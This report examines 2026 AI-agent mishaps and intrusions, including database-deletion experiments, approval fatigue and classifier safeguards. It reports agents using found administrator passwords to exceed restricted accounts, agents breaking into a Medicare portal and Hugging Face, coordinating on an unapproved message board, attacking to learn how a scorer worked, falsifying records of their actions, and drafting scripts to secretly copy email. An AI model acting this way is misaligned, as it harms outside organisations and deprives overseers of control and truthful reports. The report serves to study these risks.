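The three deletions happened under wide permissions, so they don't show that narrow permissions fail to help. When an agent with a read-only account tries to delete a table, the database returns an error and nobody is likely to post about it. A company that restores a table from its own backup within ten minutes has little to tell a journalist, so the public cases probably understate ordinary recoveries as well.

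A few refusals have become public because a company wanted to advertise the safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that tried to stop processes across about two thousand pods, which are small groups of running programs. The agent had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses the same classifier, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one refusal. Many of the refused commands were presumably harmless, so the 10% figure doesn't measure how many mishaps were prevented, but it does suggest that refusals vastly outnumber the deletions people write about.

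### The same mistakes with fewer rights

Kaya and colleagues varied permissions and backups separately. They publicly registered their hypotheses and decision rules in October 2026, before the main run, so that they couldn't adjust either to fit the results. In part of the study, a script rather than an AI carries out 22 typical mistakes, such as deleting a table or changing every row in it, on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite.

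The script ran each mistake under several settings, including two types of database account. The *default account* follows the database's quick-start guide and usually has unlimited rights. The *restricted account* follows the vendor's advice on *least privilege*, which means granting only the rights an application needs. It can't delete tables or change their structure, but it can delete and edit rows, because most applications have to. The researchers also repeated the mistakes with the minimum backup that each vendor's documentation describes. To measure damage, they marked every fiftieth row as protected and checked whether those rows were still missing after a recovery attempt.

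SQLite has no user accounts to restrict. On the other three databases, 53 combinations of mistake and database caused permanent loss with the default account and no backup:

| Type of mistake | Combinations with permanent loss | Restricted account prevented | Backup undid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting tables or other objects | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Deleting many rows | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| Changing many rows | 6 | 0 | 6 |
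| Changing the structure | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Running a staging cleanup on live data | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Other | 11 | 5 | 11 |
| All | 53 | 29 | 53 |

Limiting permissions prevented a little over half of the losses, and backups undid them all, including another 15 on SQLite. The count of 29 depends on which mistakes the researchers chose, and part of it is true by definition, since an account that can't change a table's structure can't make a mistake in doing so. The perfect result for backups also makes them look better than they might in practice, because no real work took place between the backup and the mistake, so restoring lost nothing. PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old. This part of the study is good evidence that the vendors' backup instructions work, but it doesn't show how many companies follow them.

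The restricted account did not stop cleanups meant for staging from running on live data. This failure is especially relevant to mishaps because acting on the wrong target was the most common cause of the incidents that Wang and colleagues examined. The account limits the kinds of action an agent can take, but it has access to both staging and live data. An account without access to live data would have prevented all three losses.

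In the replication of the SaaStr deletion, pointing the tests at a temporary database prevented every loss. This is closer to a test of limits on where an agent can act, and it supports the permissions hypothesis fairly directly, though only for one situation. Such limits are probably more effective than the restricted account's score of 29 suggests.

### Live agents with restricted accounts

In the rest of the study, language models chose the commands. Kaya and colleagues ran 9,468 trials on nine database systems, with tasks such as cleaning up staging or freeing space on a nearly full disk. The table covers the eight systems that have accounts to restrict. Each percentage comes from about 432 trials with four models.

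| System | Protected rows lost: default account | Protected rows lost: restricted | Original rows lost: default account | Original rows lost: restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
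| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0% |

The restricted account cut losses on six of the eight systems, according to the measure that the researchers had registered (the first two columns of percentages). But the trials repeat only a dozen tasks. When the researchers allowed for some of that repetition, the effect was clear only on Valkey and Kafka, and with a stricter test it wasn't clear on any single system.

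The results look less favourable in the columns for original rows, which exclude trials where the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table, stored next to the live data. Across all nine systems with the default account, that copy was the only loss in 215 of the 392 trials that lost data. In most of those 215 trials, the task had told the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the copy was not on the list. The researchers added this measure after seeing their first results, so it deserves somewhat less trust, but it is closer to what a company would mean by losing its data.

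Across the eight systems, the restricted account reduced the number of trials that lost original rows from 150 to 80. Nearly all of that drop came from Valkey and Kafka, where the restricted account withholds the commands that did most of the damage. On the other six systems, the number fell from 88 to 80. The Valkey drop was also partly due to the test's layout. Every connection started in the live database, so a careless command meant to empty staging emptied the live data instead.

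The restricted account hardly changed the loss of original rows on PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse because it still allowed ordinary deletes. In the task about freeing disk space, in 6 of 36 paired trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL, the database refused to let the agent delete or empty a whole table, and the agent then deleted rows from that table one command later or soon after. A third to just over half of the original-row losses on these four systems came from a planted instruction in a support note, so they were attacks, not mishaps. Those losses happened about equally often with both accounts, so leaving them out would barely change the comparison.

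A restricted account also protects little if the agent can read the credentials for a more powerful one. In 106 of the main trials with restricted accounts, the agent came across an administrator's password that the researchers had stored in a table. It used the password in 24 of those trials, mostly to make a change that the task required but its own account didn't allow. PocketOS's agent had likewise found its key in an unrelated file.

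Recovery undid most of the losses on the two systems that can reverse some deletions by default. Cassandra saves a snapshot before anyone deletes or empties a table. With the default account, agents destroyed protected rows in 62 of 432 trials on Cassandra, and the snapshots brought back every one. On ClickHouse, which keeps deleted tables for a few minutes, recovery cut the number of trials with losses from 68 to 18. The researchers tested recovery only after seeing the first results, by replaying the commands and starting the recovery seconds later. Cassandra's snapshots don't protect against row-by-row edits, which caused the single permanent loss on that system.

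These results come from small open models, most with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Commercial agents may make fewer mistakes, or find more ways around a refusal. Kaya and colleagues also recorded whether protected rows were lost, but not how much those rows were worth. Their experiment therefore tests whether narrower permissions make a loss less likely, while the hypothesis is about the size of the loss. They build a database tool called LibreDB Studio and disclosed that a clear advantage for the database's own restrictions over command filters would favor its design. The results gave little support for such an advantage, so this conflict of interest is not a strong reason to doubt them.

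### What companies changed

SaaStr, in *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, called the agent's direct access to the production database the biggest issue. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that, within days, Replit began giving every new app separate development and production databases. According to Replit's current documentation, *Development and production*, the agent can read live data through a copy called a read replica but cannot modify the production database.

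This limit on where the agent can act would almost certainly have prevented the SaaStr deletion. But when a user publishes an app, Replit applies any changes in the structure of the development database to the live one. An agent that deletes a column in development could therefore still cause a loss of live data once a person publishes the app.

Railway mainly improved recovery. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that deletions requested by a program now have the same 48-hour delay as those made on its website. Abdelwahab adds that the company delays the deletion of backups. His only promise about keys is to review how clearly the site explains what each one can do. An agent with an account-wide key can presumably still take a customer's service offline, but the customer then has two days to undo the deletion. PocketOS noticed its deletion almost at once, so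 the delay would have given it ample time.

The company made both changes after a public embarrassment, and they probably reduced the chance of an exact repeat. They apply to all of its customers but don't help customers of other hosting companies. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many deletions either change has prevented or reversed.

Makers of coding tools also changed their approval settings, though mainly to reduce interruptions. Zhong and colleagues compared six tools. Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let the agent change any file in the project without asking, while Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked first. Only Codex and Cursor ran commands in a sandbox by default, and both could fall back to running without one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that running commands in a sandbox without asking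 cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. This is safe only if the sandbox is set up correctly, and files inside the sandbox are still unprotected.

Claude Code's classifier, called auto mode, is a compromise between asking the user to approve every action and never asking for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it in March as a research preview. On 14 August, it became the default for new sessions on most of the company's individual and team plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives *approval fatigue* as a reason for building it, since people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention to what they approve.

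### Approving without reading

Anthropic's article on the new default has the most detailed figures on approval fatigue. Users approved 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. This is weak evidence of carelessness on its own, since most commands are probably safe and a careful person would approve them too. Stronger evidence is that by June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. In another analysis of Anthropic's data, summarised in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose as they gained experience.

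Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with one for a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

If 25% of sessions skip approval, and users in the rest refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands, approval would stop only about 10% of dangerous commands (0.75 × 0.136). The true figure could be quite a bit higher. The testers were working in someone else's test project, where they had nothing to lose from a deletion, and people are likely to take more care with their own database. Anthropic also had a reason to make manual approval look bad, because it was about to replace manual approval. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may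 have made them more careful. Even so, 10% is far below the result in Wang and colleagues' replications, where a simulated user's approvals prevented all harm.

Independent surveys suggest the same, though they rely on self-reports and smaller samples. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved some actions without close review.

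Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to review their actions less. The 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approvals without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to be just that heavy users hear about more problems and approve more.

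Confirmation rules are part of an agent's permissions, but if a developer approves nearly everything, an agent that has to ask can do almost as much damage as one that doesn't. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, recommend that tools not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

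Some approval prompts give even a careful reader very little information. In 31 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the user had approved a command whose effects were hard to see. For example, a prompt to run a setup script doesn't show what the script will delete. Automatic approval played a part in 80 reports, including a few of those 31.

It is less certain that auto mode reduces real losses. Anthropic compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. The comparison also doesn't show how many sessions of each kind went unflagged. Auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers, and a large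 number of users now rely on the same classifier.

Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems, even though it found that people miss most dangerous commands. Someone who approves only one important change a day may well read it properly. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests.

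## Agents that entered other organisations' systems in 2026

Narrow permissions protect a system only if the agent can't get around them. In 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into systems run by other organisations, which had given them no access. Most of these intrusions happened while the developers were testing or training models, in some cases with the usual safeguards switched off. The owners of the systems hadn't chosen to use an agent, and backups would have done little for them because the agents mainly read and copied information instead of destroying it.

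### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, OpenAI used an internal agent to research public spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that an Australian minister tabled in parliament. The agent, which lacked the safeguards that OpenAI's public models usually have, tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, it got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

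The agent read non-public statistics, file names and parts of the portal's program files and settings, and it created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that it had read patient records, deleted anything or kept its access. According to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the portal held only aggregate figures and no personal medical data, which supports OpenAI's finding on patient records.

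OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company told the government 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first looked at the email a day and a half later. They rated the impact as low and took the portal offline on 15 September. The public heard about the intrusion on 24 September.

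ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". At a parliamentary hearing in October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded that the response "was not good enough". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). What the public knows about such intrusions therefore depends heavily on what developers choose to look for and disclose.

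Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and said that visits to three other government sites looked entirely normal (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state sites. It reported one of these cases, in New South Wales, within 48 hours, which Kwon attributed to new real-time monitoring (Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026)).

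On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, AI companies will have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and a new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties. But the recommendation itself, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only that the government should "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit. The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027 and has not released the review's findings.

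OpenAI will probably face no penalty in Australia for the June breach. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, but nobody seems to have tested this claim. The article also says federal police did not investigate because they had received no formal report of a crime.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which agents must attack a given piece of software. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure what they could do, and meant to keep them isolated from the internet. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

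OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They also obtained a limited amount of private data and login details for the company's messaging system, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. The post's timeline is more alarming because it lists administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Cross (2026) writes in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* that Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its systems. That would be the heaviest known damage in these cases, but the claim comes from a small news site and needs confirmation.

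The agents also harmed their own developer, OpenAI. They overloaded one of the company's internal services until it failed on 4 July, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, investigated the agents' behaviour with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

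Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They had already worked out the answers to submit, but their reasoning shows they expected the scorer to reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and much less to steal answers. OpenAI's August account calls looking up solutions a primary driver, but it also says many agents continued for days after finding the correct answer. METR's explanation fits that behaviour better. The attack gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's scorer never made the check they were trying to pass.

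Unlike the agents in the harmful sessions that Wang and colleagues reviewed, some that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was outside their task or arguably unauthorised, and then continued. At least one agent declined to take part. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

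METR's findings have limits because its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says this removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, objected that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the US board that investigates transport accidents.

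Disclosure was much faster than in the Medicare case. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A security alert at OpenAI on 19 July led the company to discover their role, which it made public on 21 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

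OpenAI had chances to notice the problem before the July attack. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't grasp what this meant. An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found that agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and begun probing the site by 13 May. He told Reuters that catching this could have prevented the July attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. That is easier to say in hindsight, but OpenAI has also conceded that it should have responded to some early signals.

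### Tests at Anthropic, Google and elsewhere

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, dates the earliest of these tests to April and reports that a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. According to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a configuration error in some of the year's incidents left models with internet access although the developer had told them they were in a simulation. Attacking a real company in a supposed simulation resembles an ordinary mishap such as the one at PocketOS, where an agent deleted live data after guessing that its command would affect only the staging copy.

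Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to bzh.life, which gives no details of the damage. Irregular, an outside company, ran the test and was also the tester in a case involving Meta. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, counted 19 unsanctioned live actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). The count doesn't show whether any of the actions hurt anyone.

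| Date in 2026 | Developer | What the agents entered | Known damage | Delay before disclosure | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic | Three organisations | A malicious package ran on 15 systems | Up to about three months | None known |
| May | Google | Three companies | Unknown | Unclear | None known |
| 19 June | OpenAI | Medicare statistics portal | Non-public statistics and internal files read; portal taken offline | 83 days to the government, 97 to the public | Review; plans for a reporting law and a regulator |
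| 11–13 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face's production systems | Private data and login details taken; some test data made public | 10 days from the start of the attack | Lawsuit by California |

### How many incidents, and at what cost

After July, OpenAI searched its old records and kept finding more incidents. It disclosed six in September, the first under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). On 16 October it disclosed four more, which involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two of the new incidents "critical", but it had taken months to discover and disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). It acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had made them public.

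By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026). That phrase could cover behaviour much milder than a break-in, and one incident can affect several organisations, so agents did not necessarily break into 100 organisations.

The clearest cost in dollars is OpenAI's own. In October it said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search, using about 7,000 specialised processors. That is roughly $3 per processor per hour, so the figure is probably mostly the value of computing time. Two months at that rate would cost $30 million, or level 7.5 on the logarithmic scale, far more than any known loss from a deletion or an unwanted purchase. This is spending on finding out what happened, so it shouldn't be added to the victims' losses. Neither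 Hugging Face nor the Australian government seems to have published its own costs.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had made misleading statements about safety and that its testing was a public nuisance. He called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). That number comes from OpenAI, which had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and no court had ruled on the claims (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*).

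The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, a defendant would owe $200,000, less than OpenAI was spending on its search every day. But the court could count far more violations, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Court-ordered changes to OpenAI's testing could matter more than the penalties or the loss of those profits.

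### Mishaps, near misses or something worse

The intrusions meet the definition of a mishap, since the developers did not intend them and no attacker caused them. The cybersecurity tests are more arguable, because people had asked the agents to attack something and the agents attacked the wrong target. OpenAI had asked the Medicare agent to look up spending figures, not to attack anything, which makes that breach in one way more troubling than the attack on Hugging Face, although it did much less damage.

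In most of the documented cases, real organisations had private data exposed or had to take systems offline, so few count as near misses. One near miss became public on 18 November, when OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them (Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*).

OpenAI calls the July attack a "warning shot" and says its models took actions that no human directed. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. That is plausible, and it would mean that customers face less risk than the tests suggest. But OpenAI is assessing its own safeguards, and METR's investigators did not check the claim. Even if it is true, outsiders are still exposed to a developer's unreleased models, whether or not they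 use its products.

Bonta calls the attack predictable and blames a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). The cases at Anthropic and Google support his point that the problem is widespread, but they don't excuse the missed warnings or the 29 days before OpenAI emailed Australia. In TechRadar, a manager at the security company Forescout mainly blames a familiar failure of containment, in which the technology enforced a different boundary from the one in the instructions.

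The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the events "significant loss of control" and warns that the next ones could happen in financial markets. Ajeya Cotra, who published forecasts for 2026 and was one of METR's investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. OpenAI regained control, quarantined the research model and delayed some training runs, so the attack fell well short of the unrecoverable loss of control that she had given a 0.5% chance.

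Some agents went beyond clumsiness and looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Such falsification is much closer to Goertzel's sordid stumble than deleting a database is, although the agents seem to have been trying only to pass a test.

The intrusions also reveal a gap in the formula for expected loss, because the agents had no permissions on the systems they entered. When an agent can break into other systems, its owner's permissions no longer limit the damage it can do.

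The attack on Hugging Face, unlike a typical accidental deletion, is probably the kind of conduct that California's law on catastrophic risk covers, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But the attack did too little harm to qualify, with no reported deaths or injuries and no sign of losses near $1 billion.

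## Did limited ability keep the harm small?

The agents' limited ability may also have kept losses small, but "too weak to do much harm" can mean two things. One is that weak agents make more mistakes, so mishaps should become less common as models improve. The other is that they can't carry out anything large, in which case the worst possible mishap should grow with ability. If both are true, better models would cause fewer accidents, but the worst ones would be bigger.

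### Do better models make fewer destructive mistakes?

OpenAI tests whether its coding agents leave a user's changes alone and avoid deleting data. The scores below for the first five models come from OwnYourAI's copy of OpenAI's table. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) adds a sixth model and a harder test, in which the agent has to undo its own changes after a long session without undoing the user's.

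| Model | Destructive actions avoided | User's work preserved, harder test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 66% | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70% | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 75% | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 76% | 18% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 88% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 86% | 53% |

The largest jump in the first column came from training against the mistake being tested. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a simulated user made conflicting edits during training, and the model earned a reward if it didn't revert them. OpenAI then built the test to check whether this had worked. On the harder test, the same model did worse than its predecessor, and the score rose only after OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 on that skill too. The gains seem to come more from training against particular mistakes than from general ability, so mistakes that nobody trained against could persist in much more capable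 models.

OpenAI's flagship models improved more steeply, according to the company's figures. Tenten reports that unintended behaviour on OpenAI's computer-use test fell from 22.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% with GPT-6 Astra. With an automatic reviewer, the rates were 4.3% and 1.8%. Adding the reviewer to the older model therefore reduced unintended behaviour almost as much as switching to the new model did.

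Sol scored far worse than Astra, but it was a leading model when it came out in mid-2026, and users soon reported deletions. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) lists three cases. Matt Shumer, head of the AI company OthersideAI, said Sol had wiped nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup. The developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database after the agent ran "destructive integration tests" that he hadn't asked for. A third user reported deleted files. Vaughan writes that every reported case happened with full access and no sandbox, which suggests that permissions still mattered a great deal with a strong model.

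Independent tests give the error claim less support. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 716 tasks in sandboxed software projects. Some projects contained planted instructions, some contained a warning in a file such as the README, and 186 tasks offered the agent a risky shortcut with no attacker involved. Rule-based software checked the agent's commands and the final state of the project, and a language model checked for harm that the rules had missed.

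The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, did something harmful in 54.7% of the runs that counted. The more useful comparison is within the Qwen3.5 family, whose models differ greatly in their number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model:

| Model | Parameters | Harmful runs, all tasks | Harmful runs, risky shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 78.6% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35 billion | 77.3% | 67.3% |
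| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 73.4% | 64.0% |

Overall, a model 44 times as large was only about five percentage points better. On the risky shortcuts, which most resemble mishaps, the gap was 11 points. That improvement is probably real, but modest for such a difference in size. Every task contains a hazard, so these rates don't apply to everyday use. The benchmark also counts a run as harmful whether the agent loosens a file's permissions or wipes a database, so it doesn't measure the size of losses.

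The database experiment doesn't establish whether more capable models cause less harm. With the default account, permanent loss ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% among the four main models that Kaya and colleagues tested, but all four have 8 to 12 billion parameters. Small extra runs with a smaller and a larger model showed no clear effect of size. The replications by Wang and colleagues are somewhat more encouraging, since 23 of the reported mistakes recurred only with older or weaker models. Some mistakes do fade as models improve, but too slowly and unevenly to expect mishaps to disappear with the next few models.

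### Agents that look safe because they fail

An agent that can't do its task often can't do any damage either. *SABER* leaves such failures out of its main harm rate so that models get no credit for inability. DeepSeek-V3 failed harmlessly in 26.1% of runs and the newer V3.2 in 13.8%. V3.2 was better at completing tasks, and it caused harm in about 69% of all runs, including these failures, compared with about 54% for V3.

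Kaya and colleagues found that on three of their nine database systems, the small models completed only 8% to 26% of ordinary tasks with the default account. This lack of skill partly explains why the models attempted less damage there. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) reports that in several kinds of scenario, 66% to 83% of phone-use agents' failures were cases where the agent did nothing useful, rather than cases where it made an unsafe choice.

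Strong models can also look safe because they don't finish their tasks. *SEAM* (2026) gives computer-use agents tasks whose harm is visible only on the screen, each paired with a harmless version. In one condition, GPT-6.1-sol at high reasoning effort did harm in only 0.2% of runs but ran out of steps in 93%. Claude Opus 5 stopped on roughly a quarter to a third of the harmless tasks. A low rate of harm is good evidence for the error claim only if the agent also completes ordinary tasks.

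### Can better models do larger damage?

METR measures a model's ability by its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's January 2026 table gave a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The time horizon grew roughly sixteenfold or more in a little over a year.

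A simple model shows why this could matter. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every hour of work, and its horizon is *h* hours, its chance of completing a task of *T* hours is

**P = (1/2)^(T/h)**

An agent with a one-hour time horizon would have about a 0.1% chance of completing a ten-hour task, while an agent with a 16-hour horizon would have about a 65% chance. A break-in that requires many correct steps in a row would be nearly impossible for the weaker agent and quite feasible for the stronger one.

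Deleting a database can take a single command, as it did at PocketOS, and even an agent limited to tasks of a few minutes could have sent it. The claim that limited ability kept the harm small is therefore plausible for damage that requires long, skilled work, but plainly wrong where somebody has already given the agent the access it needs.

Better models also try harder when something blocks them. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks and simulated common errors, such as missing files and web pages. Five of the 13 kinds of unsafe behaviour they tracked, including searching outside the task and getting around access limits, became steadily more common from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and also increased from the smallest version of GPT-5.4 to the largest. The researchers call this evidence limited because they ran most models only a small number of times.

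In one trial, an agent running GPT-5.2 was supposed to read a text file on a researcher's website, but the file didn't exist. The agent wrote a program to guess other addresses, found the researcher's GitHub account and read every text file there. One file held AI safety test questions, including requests for instructions on making a bioweapon. OpenAI blocked the account the agent was using, and eventually university administrators and campus security got involved. A weaker agent would probably have reported that the file was missing.

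The intrusions of 2026 fit the ceiling claim, since agents reached systems whose owners had given them no access. However, METR's two figures are for Anthropic's models, while an unreleased OpenAI model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The figures show how fast the field was moving but don't measure that model's ability. The timing is also weaker evidence than it looks, because earlier intrusions may have gone unnoticed. OpenAI found many of its incidents only when it searched old records.

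### Unusual access

A sceptic could reply that the agents' circumstances mattered more than their ability. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards, told them to attack software and run a very large number of them at once. The number alone could make up for much of their lack of ability. In the simple model above, an agent with a one-hour horizon has about a 0.1% chance of completing a ten-hour task, but if 700 such agents tried independently, at least one would have about a 50% chance of succeeding. Copies of a model tend to fail for the same reasons, so the actual benefit of running many would be smaller.

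Wang and colleagues tested the first step of the July incident, the agents' use of an unapproved message board. They used 70 agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and weaker model, and 35 of them lacked a key they needed. When the settings listed the board, 11 of those 35 asked for their key on it. No agent posted when the settings listed a read-only site instead. So this step didn't require a leading model. Ability most plausibly mattered in the break-in itself, which the researchers couldn't rebuild offline.

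The replication of the Medicare intrusion supports the sceptic more strongly. Five current models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions. They entered it in none of the 30 control sessions. If the real agent got in by a similarly easy route, access explains that case better than skill does. But the replication had to simplify a real government portal, which may have made entry easier.

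Still, the agents had to find their own way into Hugging Face, since neither weaker safeguards nor running more agents gave them an account there. A sufficiently weak model could not have got in, however many copies OpenAI ran.

### Fewer mistakes and larger losses

Both claims can be true of the same model, as with GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI replayed employees' coding tasks with Astra, it found about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as with Sol. Yet Astra is the first model OpenAI rates "Critical" in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

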